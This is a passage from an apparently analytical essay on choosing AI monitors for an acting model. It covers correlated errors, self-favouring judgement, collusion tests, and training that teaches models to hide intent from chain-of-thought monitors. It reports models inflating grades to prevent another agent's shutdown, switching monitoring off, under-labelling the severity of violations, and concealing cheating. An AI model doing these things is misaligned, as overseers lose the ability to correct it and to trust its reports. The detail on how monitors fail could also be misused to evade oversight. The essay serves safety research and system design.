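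The gap was wider for stronger models. The better a model was at solving the problems, the more often it accepted wrong answers from itself or its own family, while its acceptance of other families' wrong answers fell slightly. Lu and colleagues suspect that strong reasoning models already check their work while solving, which leaves little for a second check by a similar model to find. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of the answers from Qwen3 models and in 1–2% of those from the older Llama3 and Qwen2.5 models.

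If this explanation carries over to a hybrid, a monitor from the acting model's family might mostly repeat the in-line safety reasoning, which is the acting model's check on itself. This is an inference, because the study tested problems with known answers, not conduct under written rules. Lu and colleagues also counted a base model and the chat model made from it as different families, so their comparison doesn't isolate the effect of a shared base. Rules may leave more room for shared misreadings than mathematics does, or less if the specification is clear.

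### Why another developer's model may not be independent

Buying the monitor from a different company probably reduces shared mistakes less than a builder would hope. Kim and colleagues measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. The average was 60% across 71 models on one public leaderboard, compared with 33% if models chose randomly among the wrong options. On another leaderboard, with 349 models, it was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

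On the larger leaderboard, agreement was about 7 percentage points higher when two models shared a developer and about 8 points higher when they shared a base architecture. These are modest additions to an average that is already three times the chance level. On the smaller leaderboard, agreement was 5.5 points higher for each standard deviation increase in one model's accuracy, but only 2.2 points higher when the models came from the same company. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same wrong answer in 99.9% of the cases where both were wrong, although nobody has announced any connection between them.

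These rates don't translate directly into ρ, because they describe which wrong answer two models choose when both fail, and a monitor that can only allow or flag has only one way to miss a violation. The builder needs to know how often both models fail together, which is closer to what CAPA measures.

Results measured with CAPA support the same conclusion. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models by accuracy and compared each with models of similar ability from other developers. The more capable the models were, the more their mistakes overlapped beyond chance. Question difficulty explained little of this trend, and a preliminary comparison suggested that a different architecture might not be enough to reverse it. All of this evidence comes from multiple-choice questions and models from early 2025 or before. If the trend has continued, replacing both the acting model and the monitor with better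 ones could make their mistakes more correlated, even if each makes fewer.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reports a more dramatic figure that deserves less weight. Spiro asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of 568 events whose outcomes are now known, and defined a model's error as its forecast minus the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). The correlations between the errors of each pair of models were 0.74, 0.75 and 0.82. Removing questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training made little difference. Spiro concludes that consulting all three models is only slightly more informative than consulting one, and suggests overlapping training data, similar training on human feedback and similar architectures as possible reasons.

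However, his measure produces high correlations even for unrelated forecasters, because both forecasters' errors are calculated from the same outcome. If two people independently picked a random number between 0 and 1 for every question, and half of the events happened, their errors would correlate at 0.75. All three models overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is better evidence of a common flaw. Human forecasters as a group also did much better on the same questions, so chance alone doesn't explain the models' errors. The study thus supports the view that a second vendor doesn't guarantee independence, but its average correlation of 0.77 isn't a suitable value for the formula above.

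### When both models rely on the same evidence

Even unrelated models will make the same mistake if they are given the same false record. In *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors*, Zanolini (2026) separated the effect of shared evidence from the choice of model. An agent proposed payments, and twelve small monitors decided whether to approve each one. Zanolini made three monitors from each of four open models, one to read the supplier's invoice, one the company's own vendor record and one the supplier's web portal. Zanolini then supplied manipulated evidence and recorded which monitors failed together.

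In every set of monitors that reliably approved a fraudulent payment, all the monitors read the same source. Across the 66 pairs of monitors, failing together had a rank correlation of 0.698 with reading the same source and 0.010 with being the same model. Three copies of one model reading three different sources therefore protected against fraud better than three different models reading the same source.

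Newer models from three developers followed the same pattern in a less formal part of the study. Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.1 Pro returned the same verdict in all 1,020 tests, and they were wrong exactly when someone had replaced the details in the source they were reading. But when a document showed signs of tampering though its details were correct, Opus rejected 30% of the payments, while Astra and Gemini 4 Argon rejected none. Models from different developers may differ more in their false alarms than in what they miss.

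A rule that allowed a payment only when monitors reading at least two different sources had approved it blocked 0.9% of correct payments. The best rule that counted votes regardless of source was equally safe but blocked 7.4%. Zanolini had registered predictions of both results in advance, along with a stricter prediction that failed. Under one attack, only monitors that read the invoice approved a correct payment, so no rule based on these twelve monitors could be both safe and useful against every attack. Adding a simple program that compares the payment with the vendor record solved this, because persuasive text cannot affect the program's result.

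The choice of base model may still matter. A false invoice can mislead only a model that reads it, so the experiment's design makes failures depend on which sources each model reads. Mistakes about sound evidence, which are the main concern on the shared drive, could depend much more on the base model. The monitors also did not read the agent's reasoning, and the experiment used only one synthetic payment task.

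Still, the finding matters for a hybrid because its two models share evidence by design. If the directory listing names the wrong owner, the agent will reason correctly from a false fact and the monitor will confirm it, whatever their base models. The builder could have the monitor fetch the owner from the file system's permission records, or have an ordinary program compare those records with the requester's name. Either check takes fewer resources than a second model family and removes a cause of error that a second family would not. The monitor's reliance on the agent's account is harder to remove, since the hybrid is designed to have the monitor read that account.

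### Predicting an action and judging it

There is a serious argument for choosing a monitor that resembles the acting model. It comes from Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, who define an ideal monitor and ask why real ones fall short. The ideal monitor reads the prompt and the reasoning but not the action. It knows exactly how likely each action is to follow from that reasoning, and whether each action would be a violation:

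P(violation | prompt, reasoning) = Σ P(action | prompt, reasoning) × P(violation | prompt, action),

where the sum runs over all possible actions. A real monitor can go wrong in either factor. Anwar and colleagues call the error in predicting the action the information gap and the error in judging it the elicitation error. They measure each with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, and prove that the real monitor's accuracy falls short of the ideal by at most √(2 × (information gap + elicitation error)).

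A model that monitors itself has an information gap of zero, because it can predict its own actions with its own probabilities. Anwar and colleagues use this to explain an earlier experiment by Stickland and Korbak, in which the best monitor for a model trained to hide information in its reasoning was the model itself. A sibling such as gpt-oss-safeguard might keep some of this advantage, but the proof covers only an identical model. Fine-tuning changes a model's probabilities, and nobody knows how much of the advantage survives.

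The two factors can differ, as in this invented case. The agent has written that the colleague's folder "looks unused" but has not yet issued a command. From this point it deletes the folder 80% of the time, and any deletion would be a violation.

| Monitor | Expected chance of deletion | Chance it gives that deletion is a violation | Estimated risk before the command | Estimated risk once it sees the command |
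|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 80% | 100% | 80% | 100% |
| Same base model | 75% | 10% | 7.5% | 10% |
| Different base model | 30% | 100% | 30% | 100% |

The monitor whose base model is related to the agent's predicts the agent's actions well, but it also makes the agent's mistake of treating an abandoned folder as acceptable to delete. The unrelated monitor predicts those actions poorly, but it is the only one that flags the delete command. Predicting the agent well doesn't help once that command is visible.

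A hybrid that holds each command until the monitor has read it is normally in this second position, so a sibling loses most of its advantage. That advantage would matter more in a system meant to stop the agent mid-reasoning, before there is a command to inspect, and it could also matter if the reasoning is hard to read. The UK AI Security Institute's tools sometimes missed passages in GPT-6 Astra's terse notes, and a model that abbreviates in the same way might have caught them.

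Anwar and colleagues expect elicitation error to dominate in current models, which have little ability to hide information in their reasoning. One of their examples is a monitor distracted by a misleading rationalisation, much like the argument about the abandoned folder. They recommend reducing this error with a more capable monitor, more computation or better ways of eliciting the judgement. None of these requires the monitor to share a base model with the model it reads, and the evidence on judges suggests that sharing one would make the monitor's judgement worse.

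One proposed way to reduce the information gap without using a sibling is to adapt the monitor on samples of the acting model's prompts, reasoning and outputs. An unrelated monitor could then learn, for example, what the acting model usually does after writing that a folder looks unused, although training on another model's output carries its own risk.

### What a common base may pass on

The argument about shared errors assumes that fine-tuning leaves much of the base model's behaviour in place. Pathmanathan and Huang offer some evidence for this. Their small student models still gave unsafe answers after learning to reason about safety. Besides the similarity in internal representations, they found that a student's probabilities for the next piece of text tended to be closer to the original model's when the student's answer was unsafe, as if it had fallen back on its earlier behaviour.

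After reinforcement learning, choosing the answer least like the original model still cut successful attacks by 22% to 48%, depending on the benchmark. Before that stage, the same method had lowered the students' scores by 8% on a mathematics test and 11% on a test of general knowledge. Choosing the student's most confident answer instead raised successful attacks by 46% to 87%, so confidence did not indicate that the safety training had worked.

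This doesn't prove that the base model caused the unsafe answers. Training taught the students to refuse, so almost by definition a refusal will differ from the original model's behaviour and an answer that complies will resemble it. The study also didn't test any monitors. That a monitor fine-tuned from the same base would fall back on the same habits and accept the acting model's lapses is a plausible inference, because policy labelling and safety reasoning both start from the same weights.

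Research on subliminal learning raises the possibility that traits also pass from one model to another through training data. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, describe the original finding by Cloud and colleagues. A "teacher" model that prefers some animal writes text that never mentions it, and a "student" model trained on this text acquires the preference, even when the text is only numbers. Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between models that started training from different random weights, and their theory suggested that a common starting point might be necessary.

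Tang and colleagues tested this with small models whose history they knew exactly. They counted a transfer when a student's preference exceeded that of every control student. When teacher and student were the same model, 97% of runs passed, with a median gain of 35.3 percentage points among those that passed. When the two models had the same initial weights but saw the training data in a different order, 47% passed, with a median gain of 6.0 points. When both the weights and the order differed, 19% passed, with a median gain of 0.8 points. Transfer therefore doesn't require a common base, but in these models it was far stronger with one.

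Two larger models show a similar contrast. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) trained a Qwen student model and a Llama student model on the same million number sequences, written by a Qwen model instructed to love cats. The Qwen student named the cat as its favourite animal in 57% to 80% of answers, and the Llama student did so in a few percent. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) attributes the difference to patterns of internal activity specific to each model, which help a model pick up a trait from text written by the same model.

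Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found it only with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small addition to a model instead of all its weights. The effect disappeared when they trained the whole model, and it usually faded when the standing instructions in the test differed from those in training. Tang and colleagues did observe it after training a whole model, but that model was very small. A developer who fine-tunes a monitor with LoRA and always runs it with the instructions used in training would meet both conditions that Nief and colleagues identify for the effect.

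All these experiments concern harmless preferences, and none shows that a tendency to excuse rule-breaking passes to a monitor. Reading the acting model's reasoning at run time can't transmit anything this way, because it doesn't change the monitor's weights. The risk arises if a builder trains the monitor on text or labels that the acting model produced. By inference, the worst choice would be to combine such training with a shared base. A different base gives only partial protection, since Tang and colleagues cite two studies in which preferences passed between model families through ordinary prose. Labels from people, or from a model unrelated to either, would avoid the most direct route of transmission.

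### Comparing candidate monitors

The evidence favours a monitor with a different base model from the agent's when the candidates are otherwise equal. They rarely are, and a monitor that shares the agent's base model may be more capable, cheaper to run or better at reading the agent's shorthand. A builder can choose for a particular system by setting every candidate's threshold to the same false positive rate on harmless cases, then comparing the candidates on the same collection of violations that the in-line reasoning failed to prevent.

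With 100 such violations, we would expect the two correlated monitors in the first table to miss 55 and 32. The standard error of the difference is about 7 violations if the candidates' results are independent, so a gap of 23 would be hard to attribute to chance. A gap of 5 would not justify paying for a second model family. The violations must come from the current version of the acting model, because retraining may change where it fails and therefore which monitor works best.

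The cases that every candidate misses are worth reviewing separately. If all the models read an ambiguous rule, such as the one on jointly owned files, in the same unintended way, rewriting the rule will help more than changing the monitor. If they all relied on a wrong entry in the listing, the monitor needs another source. People can learn much about the base model only from cases with a clear rule and correct evidence. Disagreements between candidates are also useful because they can reveal unclear rules before the agent has acted on the wrong reading.

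## Testing for leniency and collusion between related models

When a monitor lets a violation through, the reason is rarely clear from the log. In the shared drive example, the log would contain the agent's argument about the abandoned folder, the monitor's "allow" verdict and the deletion, whether the cause was a shared error, leniency or collusion. In a shared error, the monitor makes the same mistake as the agent and treats an unused folder as having no owner. A lenient monitor would flag the argument if it came from elsewhere, but judges it less strictly because it resembles the monitor's own work. A colluding monitor detects the violation but allows it in order to help the agent.

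Each cause needs a different remedy. A clearer rule or a different base model can correct a shared error, and changing how the case is presented to the monitor can reduce leniency. Neither will help much if the monitor has detected the violation but doesn't report it.

The monitor's own reasoning is the first thing to check. If it writes "The owner has abandoned the folder, so the rule doesn't apply," that suggests it shares the agent's error. If it writes "This breaks the ownership rule, but a flag would get the agent shut down," that would be strong evidence of collusion. A monitor that notices a flaw without flagging it isn't necessarily colluding, because it may honestly think the flaw is innocent. In Redwood Research's *Research Sabotage in ML Codebases*, models audited research code for deliberate sabotage, and Claude Opus 4.6 mostly put the chance of sabotage below 50% even when it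 proposed the correct fix. It tended to treat oddities in the code as reasonable decisions.

The monitor's reasoning, like the agent's, can leave out what decided its verdict, so a builder also needs to test the monitor's behaviour by giving it the same violations under different conditions. The table shows invented results for three monitors, each tested on the same 100 violations.

| Condition | Shared error | Leniency | Collusion |
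|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict requested inside the agent's own conversation | 40 flagged | 40 flagged | 40 flagged |
| Verdict requested in a new conversation | 42 flagged | 85 flagged | 41 flagged |
| New conversation, and a flag has no consequences for the agent | 41 flagged | 86 flagged | 78 flagged |
| Only factual questions: who owns the folder, did the owner agree, is there an exception? | 43 correct | 88 correct | 92 correct |

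The monitor with the shared error also gets the factual questions wrong. The lenient monitor improves when it reads the case in a new conversation. The colluding monitor answers the factual questions correctly but flags violations mostly when doing so doesn't hurt the agent.

Real monitors will probably show a mixture of these patterns. A monitor may also require more evidence before it triggers a serious consequence, no matter who faces it, and this would look like collusion in the third row. The builder can check for this by attaching the same consequence to an unrelated agent or a person. A colluding monitor might also recognise the test and behave well, which is a harder problem.

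Testing a detector on a model trained to collude on instruction creates another problem, because the detector may pick up the instruction instead of the decision to collude. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (2026) raises this concern about probes that look for collusion in the activations of cooperating agents. It recommends comparing runs that have the same prompt but end in different decisions, and adding cases where the agents have a goal but no instruction to collude.

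### How a model judges its own previous turn

Leniency is the best-documented problem specific to related models. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) measured it in *Self-Attribution Bias* by keeping an action fixed and changing where it appeared in a conversation. Chat models receive a conversation as a series of turns, each marked as the user's or the assistant's. In the baseline, the researchers put the action in a user turn of a new conversation and asked for a rating. In the "previous turn" format, the action appeared in an earlier assistant turn, as if the model had just taken it, and the user then asked for a rating. In the "same turn" format, the model produced the action and the rating in a single reply.

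Ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI rated software patches and actions taken with tools, such as forwarding confidential documents by email. They tended to rate an action as safer or more correct when it appeared in their own turn, though not every model did so on every task.

For patches to real software projects, the projects' own tests showed which ones worked. GPT-5's ratings of its own patches had an AUROC of 0.99 in the baseline, 0.92 in the previous-turn format and 0.89 in the same-turn format. In random pairs of one working and one failing patch, the model therefore rated the failing patch higher about 1% of the time in the baseline and 11% in the same-turn format. Ratings rose more for failing patches than for working ones, so the bias was largest for the patches a monitor is most needed to catch.

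The safety results were sometimes worse. Khullar and colleagues collected patches in which a model had followed a malicious instruction hidden in the code. In one setting, the monitor was five times as likely to approve such a patch when it was presented as the monitor's own work. In the email scenarios, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking a confidential document at 9 or 10 out of 10 in the baseline, but at 0 when the leak was presented as its own action. Extreme shifts in the opposite direction were five to ten times rarer. Giving a model more room to reason did not consistently improve the results.

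The effect was strongest when a model judged something it had actually written. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches, its AUROC stayed at 0.99 even in formats that presented the patches as its own. The format alone therefore doesn't explain the drop in AUROC, and the models seem to respond to something in their own output.

This also means a test on stored transcripts can miss the problem. If another model wrote the stored actions, a builder might measure an AUROC of 0.99 and then deploy a monitor that achieves 0.89 on its own actions. Some stored cases even suggest the opposite bias. On essays from outside sources, seven of the ten models were harsher on average when the format presented the text as their own.

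Telling a model who had taken an action barely changed its ratings. Ratings of the same insecure patch typically stayed within half a point out of 10, whether the prompt named the model itself, another model or no author.

These experiments used short, simple exchanges, and the raters didn't read the reasoning behind the actions. They therefore don't show how large the bias would be for a monitor that reads a long chain of thought in its own style. Khullar and colleagues think it very unlikely that scheming caused the effect. But a lenient monitor lets violations through just as a colluding one does, so a builder who could rule out scheming would still have to test for leniency.

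### Presenting the reasoning as outside material

The remedy is to have the monitor read the agent's reasoning as outside material in a new conversation. In the shared drive example, the system would copy the request, the relevant lines of the listing, the reasoning and the delete command into a user turn, as the record of a case to audit. This costs more than asking the agent "Was that allowed?" in the original conversation, where the provider can reuse computation it has already done.

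In a comparison discussed alongside the post on *Self-Attribution Bias*, models showed hardly any systematic leniency towards their own code when they judged it in a new conversation. A monitor probably needs a new conversation for every case. If it reviews a whole task in one long conversation, its earlier approvals remain in the context as its own turns, and it may be less likely to reject the last step of a plan it has already accepted. This is an inference from the experiments, which did not test it.

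It is less clear whether the record should name the author. *Section 4b*, an outside summary of part of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model's ratings shifted by less than 0.2 points out of 10 when it was told that Claude had written a transcript. Claude Haiku 4.5, however, showed measurable favouritism.

*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found a clearer effect. Ten models each chose 20 story elements from a fixed list of 200, then rated one another's selections on a seven-point scale. The models wrote no text, so none could recognise a writing style. A selection labelled "your own" scored about 0.4 points higher than the same selection labelled as another model's, regardless of which model had made it. Judging story elements is more subjective than applying a rule on deleting files, so the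 label may affect a safety monitor less, but there is no downside to leaving it out.

Without labels, the self-preference in that experiment disappeared once Chae and colleagues accounted for the quality of the selections and the strictness of each judge. (They excluded two judges that gave nearly everything the same scores.) Studies of written answers are less reassuring. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), hiding the names of the models that wrote medical answers removed only about 8% of the judges' self-preference. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that the preference was stronger for outputs that a judge recognised as its own, particularly in coding. These results suggest that a model can respond to its own style without being told whose text it is reading, but they could also reflect shared standards instead of favouritism.

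A monitor that is lenient towards all models can easily seem to favour related ones. In *aipsy-judge* (2026), which concerns the psychological safety of chatbots, a Gemini model gave its own responses an average score of 4.14, while GPT-5 and Claude gave the same responses 3.16. But Gemini flagged 9.7% of the responses to people in crisis as failures, compared with Claude's 30.8%, so part of the gap may come from general leniency. A builder should therefore measure how strictly each candidate judges other models' reasoning before concluding that it favours related models.

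A monitor may also be too trusting of machines in general. In *Detection of adversarial intent in Human-AI teams using LLMs* (2026), models were too agreeable towards other machine agents even when their prompts told them to look for hostile ones. Starting a new conversation won't fix this, and the monitor still needs to be asked specific questions about the rule, the facts, the inference and the action.

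### When the acting model can choose its monitor

Some builders may want the agent to report its own violations as they happen, as well as have a monitor read its reasoning. Golchin and Wetter (2026), in *Monitorability Disposition in Large Reasoning Models*, gave four open models tools to do this. Each tool opened a channel to a particular monitor, and the model had to describe the misbehaviour, quote the evidence, rate its severity and explain its choice of monitor. The test cases tempted models to follow a planted hint, use a supposedly leaked answer or tailor advice to a personal attribute such as age. GPT-5 read each full session and decided which cases deserved a report.

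When reporting was optional, the models reported about 16% of those cases on average. The figure rose to 87% when the instructions required at least one use of the tools, and to 147% when they tied the model's evaluation to using the tools. A figure above 100% means the models filed more reports than there were cases.

When models could report to either an AI monitor or a human one, most preferred the AI. They wrote that it was more efficient or less of a burden, although the tool descriptions mentioned neither. Golchin and Wetter then replaced the human with a junior, a senior and a lead reviewer, whose tool descriptions differed only in job title. Of the three, the junior reviewer received the most reports and the lead received almost none. Two DeepSeek models still favoured the AI monitor, while gpt-oss-120b sent most of its reports to the junior reviewer.

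Golchin and Wetter conclude that models choose the monitor they expect to be most lenient. But the models had rated nearly everything as minor, so they may have chosen a junior monitor for the same reason people take small matters to a junior colleague. A better test would offer monitors of equal rank, some with strict records and some with lenient ones.

The models' severity ratings are a more serious problem for a builder. GPT-5 rated 478 of the reported cases as medium or high severity, but the models had labelled 474 of these as low. At least some serious cases therefore did reach a monitor, with the wrong label, although Golchin and Wetter say that the models never reported high-severity misbehaviour. A reviewer who opened only reports marked "high" would have seen none of these cases. In this study, "low" meant that the misbehaviour appeared in the reasoning but didn't affect the output,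 so a model that failed to notice the effect could have chosen the label in good faith.

The monitoring tools in the experiment only confirmed that they had received a report and did not judge it. The study therefore provides evidence about acting models' preferences, but not about collusion by monitors. It still supports not letting the agent choose its monitor. In a variant where the first attempts to use a tool failed, DeepSeek-V4-Pro switched monitoring off in 47% of runs with two channels, and gpt-oss-120b did so in 20–24% of runs. A builder can accept self-reports as extra evidence, but the system should choose the monitor, keep it running and have it reassess the severity.

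### Models that protect other agents

Potter and colleagues found in 2026 that models sometimes resist the shutdown of another agent. *Peer Preservation in LLMs* describes a replication with five models. In some scenarios, a model graded another agent whose work deserved to fail, and a failing grade would lead to that agent's shutdown. Models sometimes inflated the grade or took other unauthorised steps to keep the agent running. They usually did this more often when records described a good working relationship with it. The replication had only 50 runs per condition and confirmed the direction of the effect but not its size. For Gemini 3 Flash, some rates differed from the original by more than 20 percentage points.

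This is the closest experimental evidence of collusion, because some models' misbehavior was deliberate. In 99% of the transcripts where Kimi K2.5 misbehaved, its reasoning mentioned the conflict with its instructions and justified going against them. GPT-4.1-mini classified the transcripts, so the exact share is uncertain. The result is still a good reason for builders to log and read the monitor's reasoning as well as the agent's.

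When the replication replaced the agent with a human employee who would lose their job, models protected the person about as much, so the behaviour doesn't seem to be loyalty among AIs. The consequences of a bad grade may matter more. A sensible precaution is to tell the monitor nothing about what will happen to the agent after a flag, or about how the two have worked together, since it can decide whether the owner agreed to a deletion without either fact.

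Chen (2026), in *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, also found that a shared label matters less than it seems. In experiments with fifteen models, agents divided points between members of their own group and outsiders. A group label alone had a large effect, but that effect collapsed once agents could keep points for themselves. Agents responded instead to how they had seen group members treat each other. If this carries over to monitoring, the bigger danger might be a monitor that reads a history of other monitors ignoring violations and copies them.

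Models also vary in how willing they are to report a peer. In *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (2026), when a team had a cheating member, Claude Opus mentioned the cheating in at least 90% of its final reports, Claude Sonnet in 87%, and the other models in 0% to 20%. Telling the agents to expect an auditor made no clear difference. These agents were teammates, not monitors, and leaving something out of a report is different from declaring it harmless. But a builder who relies on a model to report misconduct should first check that it does.

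Acting models have cooperated outside the laboratory: the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 set up a message board and took unauthorised actions to help one another. There appears to be no published case of a monitor in real use recognising a violation and concealing it to benefit the model it was watching. It remains a concern that a monitor might do this because it shares a long-term goal with the acting model, but this has not been observed.

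### Whether a model should monitor itself

In March 2026, OpenAI described how its most capable models monitor nearly all of its internal coding agents. The monitor at the time was GPT-5.4 Thinking, which read everything the agents saw, did and wrote in their reasoning. A commenter objected that a model that had started scheming would decide not to report itself. Marcus Williams, who works on the monitoring at OpenAI, agreed that the company needed to watch for collusion and measure it. But on balance he thought it made sense to rely mainly on the strongest models, because most of the misbehaviour OpenAI saw was an obsession with completing the task or seeming to complete it. He added that other monitors, including older models, also read every transcript.

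Two instances of a model could collude without communicating, but they would need to share a hidden goal, and the monitor would have to recognise that the agent was pursuing it and put the goal above its instructions. In the shutdown experiments, models put another agent's survival above their instructions, but the scenarios were staged and the results don't show a lasting hidden goal. OpenAI said it had detected no scheming or sabotage in real use, but this is weak evidence against collusion because a colluding monitor wouldn't report any. The monitor had also flagged every case that employees reported independently. This is a better check, though employees probably notice clumsy violations more easily than careful ones.

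Williams's argument works well for the misbehaviour he describes. An agent that puts finishing its task above all else may delete a colleague's folder to free up space, but a monitor with the same priority finishes its task by finding violations. This trait could even help the monitor, and a stronger model should follow a long transcript better. But a monitor that mainly tries to appear finished might give a confident verdict without checking the records. Williams also leaves out shared errors, which Lu and colleagues found to be more of a problem in stronger models, so the most capable monitor may not catch the most violations by a copy of itself.

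In another reply in the same discussion, OpenAI said it expected the monitors to catch a model that was planning to evade them, because models then seemed unable to control their chains of thought. That argument is now weaker, because GPT-6 Astra can control its chain of thought when told to.

The use of several monitors is the strongest part of Williams's answer. An older model can't have acquired a goal that first arose while OpenAI was training the newer one, although similar training could have given both the same goal. A small model distilled from the newest one (trained to imitate it) would be a poorer choice because, as another commenter pointed out, it might have inherited the problem. An older monitor will miss more, particularly if the agent's reasoning is terse, but it can still add more than a second copy of the strongest model.

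How the builder combines the monitors' verdicts matters as much as which monitors they choose. Suppose the newest model has a reason to conceal 20 violations and flags none of them, while an older model flags 12. The system catches those 12 if either monitor can raise an alarm, but catches none if both must agree or if the newest model can overrule the older one. Letting either monitor raise an alarm also produces more false alarms, so someone has to review the disagreements.

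Those disagreements are the best place to look for collusion. When an older model flags a deletion that the newest model passed, a person can read both monitors' reasoning and test the case under the conditions in the first table. Williams gave no figures for how often this happens at OpenAI. Counting these cases and identifying the cause of each would do more to settle the dispute than another clean record from the strongest monitor.

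## Training the acting model without making its reasoning misleading

The way a developer trains the acting model can also produce a clean monitoring record. If training rewards the agent on the shared drive for reasoning that looks careful, the agent can earn the reward either by no longer deleting other people's folders or by still deleting them but leaving the argument about abandoned folders out of its written reasoning. Both changes reduce the number of alarms without requiring a colluding monitor or an intention to deceive.

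The hybrid is particularly vulnerable to this problem because deliberative alignment teaches a model what good safety reasoning looks like, while a monitor needs reasoning that hasn't been shaped to please a reader.

### Which graders see the reasoning

To select fine-tuning examples for deliberative alignment, Guan and colleagues give a judge model the prompt, the chain of thought and the answer, and instruct it to rate the quality of both the chain of thought and the answer. But they hide the chain of thought from the judge during reinforcement learning, because optimising it directly might encourage deceptive reasoning.

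The stages also differ in how much a grader can change the text. The filter selects from text that the model wrote before anyone graded it, so it can't create a style of argument that the model never used. If the judge keeps the best tenth of the examples, an argument that occurs in 1% of the original chains can occur in at most 10% of the remaining ones. But the filter can also remove an argument completely. If the judge marks down every chain in which the agent admits that it would like to delete the folder anyway, no such admission reaches the training data. In reinforcement learning, the model writes new text after each update and the judge grades it again, so the judge's small preferences can add up.

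### When the monitor's verdict becomes part of the reward

In March 2025, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI tested training without this precaution. They took the monitor that had caught more cheating by reading the model's reasoning and made its verdict part of the reward for coding tasks. Light pressure from this reward reduced cheating, but under heavier pressure the model kept cheating and stopped revealing its intent in its reasoning.

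An invented reward scheme shows why. The agent earns 1 point for freeing enough space and loses 2 points if the monitor flags its reasoning. If it asks the owner and gets no reply, it earns 0. If it deletes the folder and writes out its excuse, it earns −1. If it deletes the folder without mentioning the owner, and the monitor reads only the reasoning, it earns 1, so training will favour deleting the folder without mentioning the owner.

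If the 2-point penalty depended on the file permissions instead, both deletions would earn −1 and asking the owner would be the best choice. A developer can therefore penalize violations during training, as long as the penalty depends on what the agent did and not on what it wrote.

### Reasoning that developers graded by accident

Keeping reasoning away from graders is difficult in a large training run. The run combines many environments, each with its own tasks and reward function, and a mistake in any of them can expose the reasoning.

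Anthropic disclosed that a technical error had exposed the chain of thought to the reward function in about 8% of Claude Mythos Preview's training episodes. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, the error went unnoticed for a long time and also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. An earlier error had exposed the chain of thought in less than 0.01% of Opus 4.6's training samples, mostly near the end of training. Graders had also seen Opus 4's reasoning, apparently because Anthropic had not decided whether to avoid this.

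A reader's comment on the post quotes Anthropic as saying the 8% came from computer use through a graphical interface, office tasks and a small set of science and engineering environments. Tidying a shared drive is office work, so an average over all environments could understate the pressure on this agent's reasoning. Redwood Research adds that Anthropic's risk report doesn't rely much on chain-of-thought monitoring, which may explain why protecting the reasoning was not a top priority.

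The same post praised OpenAI for apparently avoiding such errors. OpenAI then built a system that detects graders with access to the reasoning. When it ran the system on past training runs, it found that the company had made the same mistake. OpenAI published an analysis in May 2026, and Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* examines it in detail. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of the trajectories (records of the model's attempts at tasks).

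OpenAI offered evidence that the mistake had done little harm. Access to the reasoning had no easily measured effect on the grader's scores, and the models' monitorability stayed fairly constant over the affected part of training. OpenAI also repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant, though not of GPT-5.4 Thinking, and found the same monitorability score.

Redwood Research mostly agreed with OpenAI. The reviewer estimated that the evidence removed 80% of the concern the error would otherwise have added about deploying the models. Large effects on the grader are unlikely, but the comparison could have missed a small one. Graders with and without access to the reasoning agreed about as often as two graders without access whose prompts differed slightly. If two graders without the reasoning disagree in 3% of cases, which the reviewer considers plausible, an effect on 1% of cases would not stand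 out.

A 1% effect could still matter in a very large training run. The reviewer guesses that the run may have used ten trillion tokens. If the reasoning affected 1% of the scores on 1.5% of the trajectories, the equivalent of 1.5 billion tokens of training would have put pressure on the reasoning. This could be more reinforcement learning than almost any published experiment has used to study how quickly such training damages monitorability.

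The damage could also fail to show up in the monitorability score. In one of the reviewer's hypothetical cases, the model mentions a power-seeking goal in 0.1% of the affected trajectories, and the grader lowers its score only for those. They would make up about 15 in a million trajectories, but the model might still learn to stop mentioning the goal. The rest of its reasoning would not change, and neither would its monitorability score. The reviewer put the chance that the training had suppressed something of this sort at perhaps 3%.

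OpenAI had tried to rule out such effects with separate experiments that deliberately put pressure on models' reasoning. All but one involved more affected samples than any released model had. Redwood Research found this convincing for the properties OpenAI measured, such as how confident the reasoning sounds. A rare admission of a bad motive might disappear at a different rate.

The reviewer's most reassuring point for a hybrid is that GPT-5.4 Thinking's reasoning would probably still show a damaging action, even if the model had learned to leave out its wider goals. A monitor could then still stop a deletion, but developers would be less likely to find out why the model keeps trying to delete things.

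### Whether fine-tuning on safety reasoning has the same effect

Redwood Research considers it plausible that the accidental grading mattered less than two ordinary parts of training. One is fine-tuning on text from earlier models, which can pass on their habit of leaving things out. The other is spillover, in which rewards for a model's answers also change its reasoning. Spillover can happen even when the chain of thought is hidden from the judge.

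Deliberative alignment trains a model on examples of safety reasoning written by a model, and training on the judge's scores for answers could also affect the reasoning. A reader of Redwood Research's review argued that fine-tuning on chains of thought could harm monitorability even when the model that wrote them was easy to monitor. The new model might learn from the examples that its reasoning should look nice, when it would otherwise have learned to write about its misaligned goals.

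Some evidence supports this concern. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that model-generated data can increase a model's control over its chain of thought. *The First Few Tokens Matter* cites experiments in which small amounts of fine-tuning had the same effect. Neither finding is specific to safety reasoning, and a model that can control its reasoning won't necessarily use that control to hide anything.

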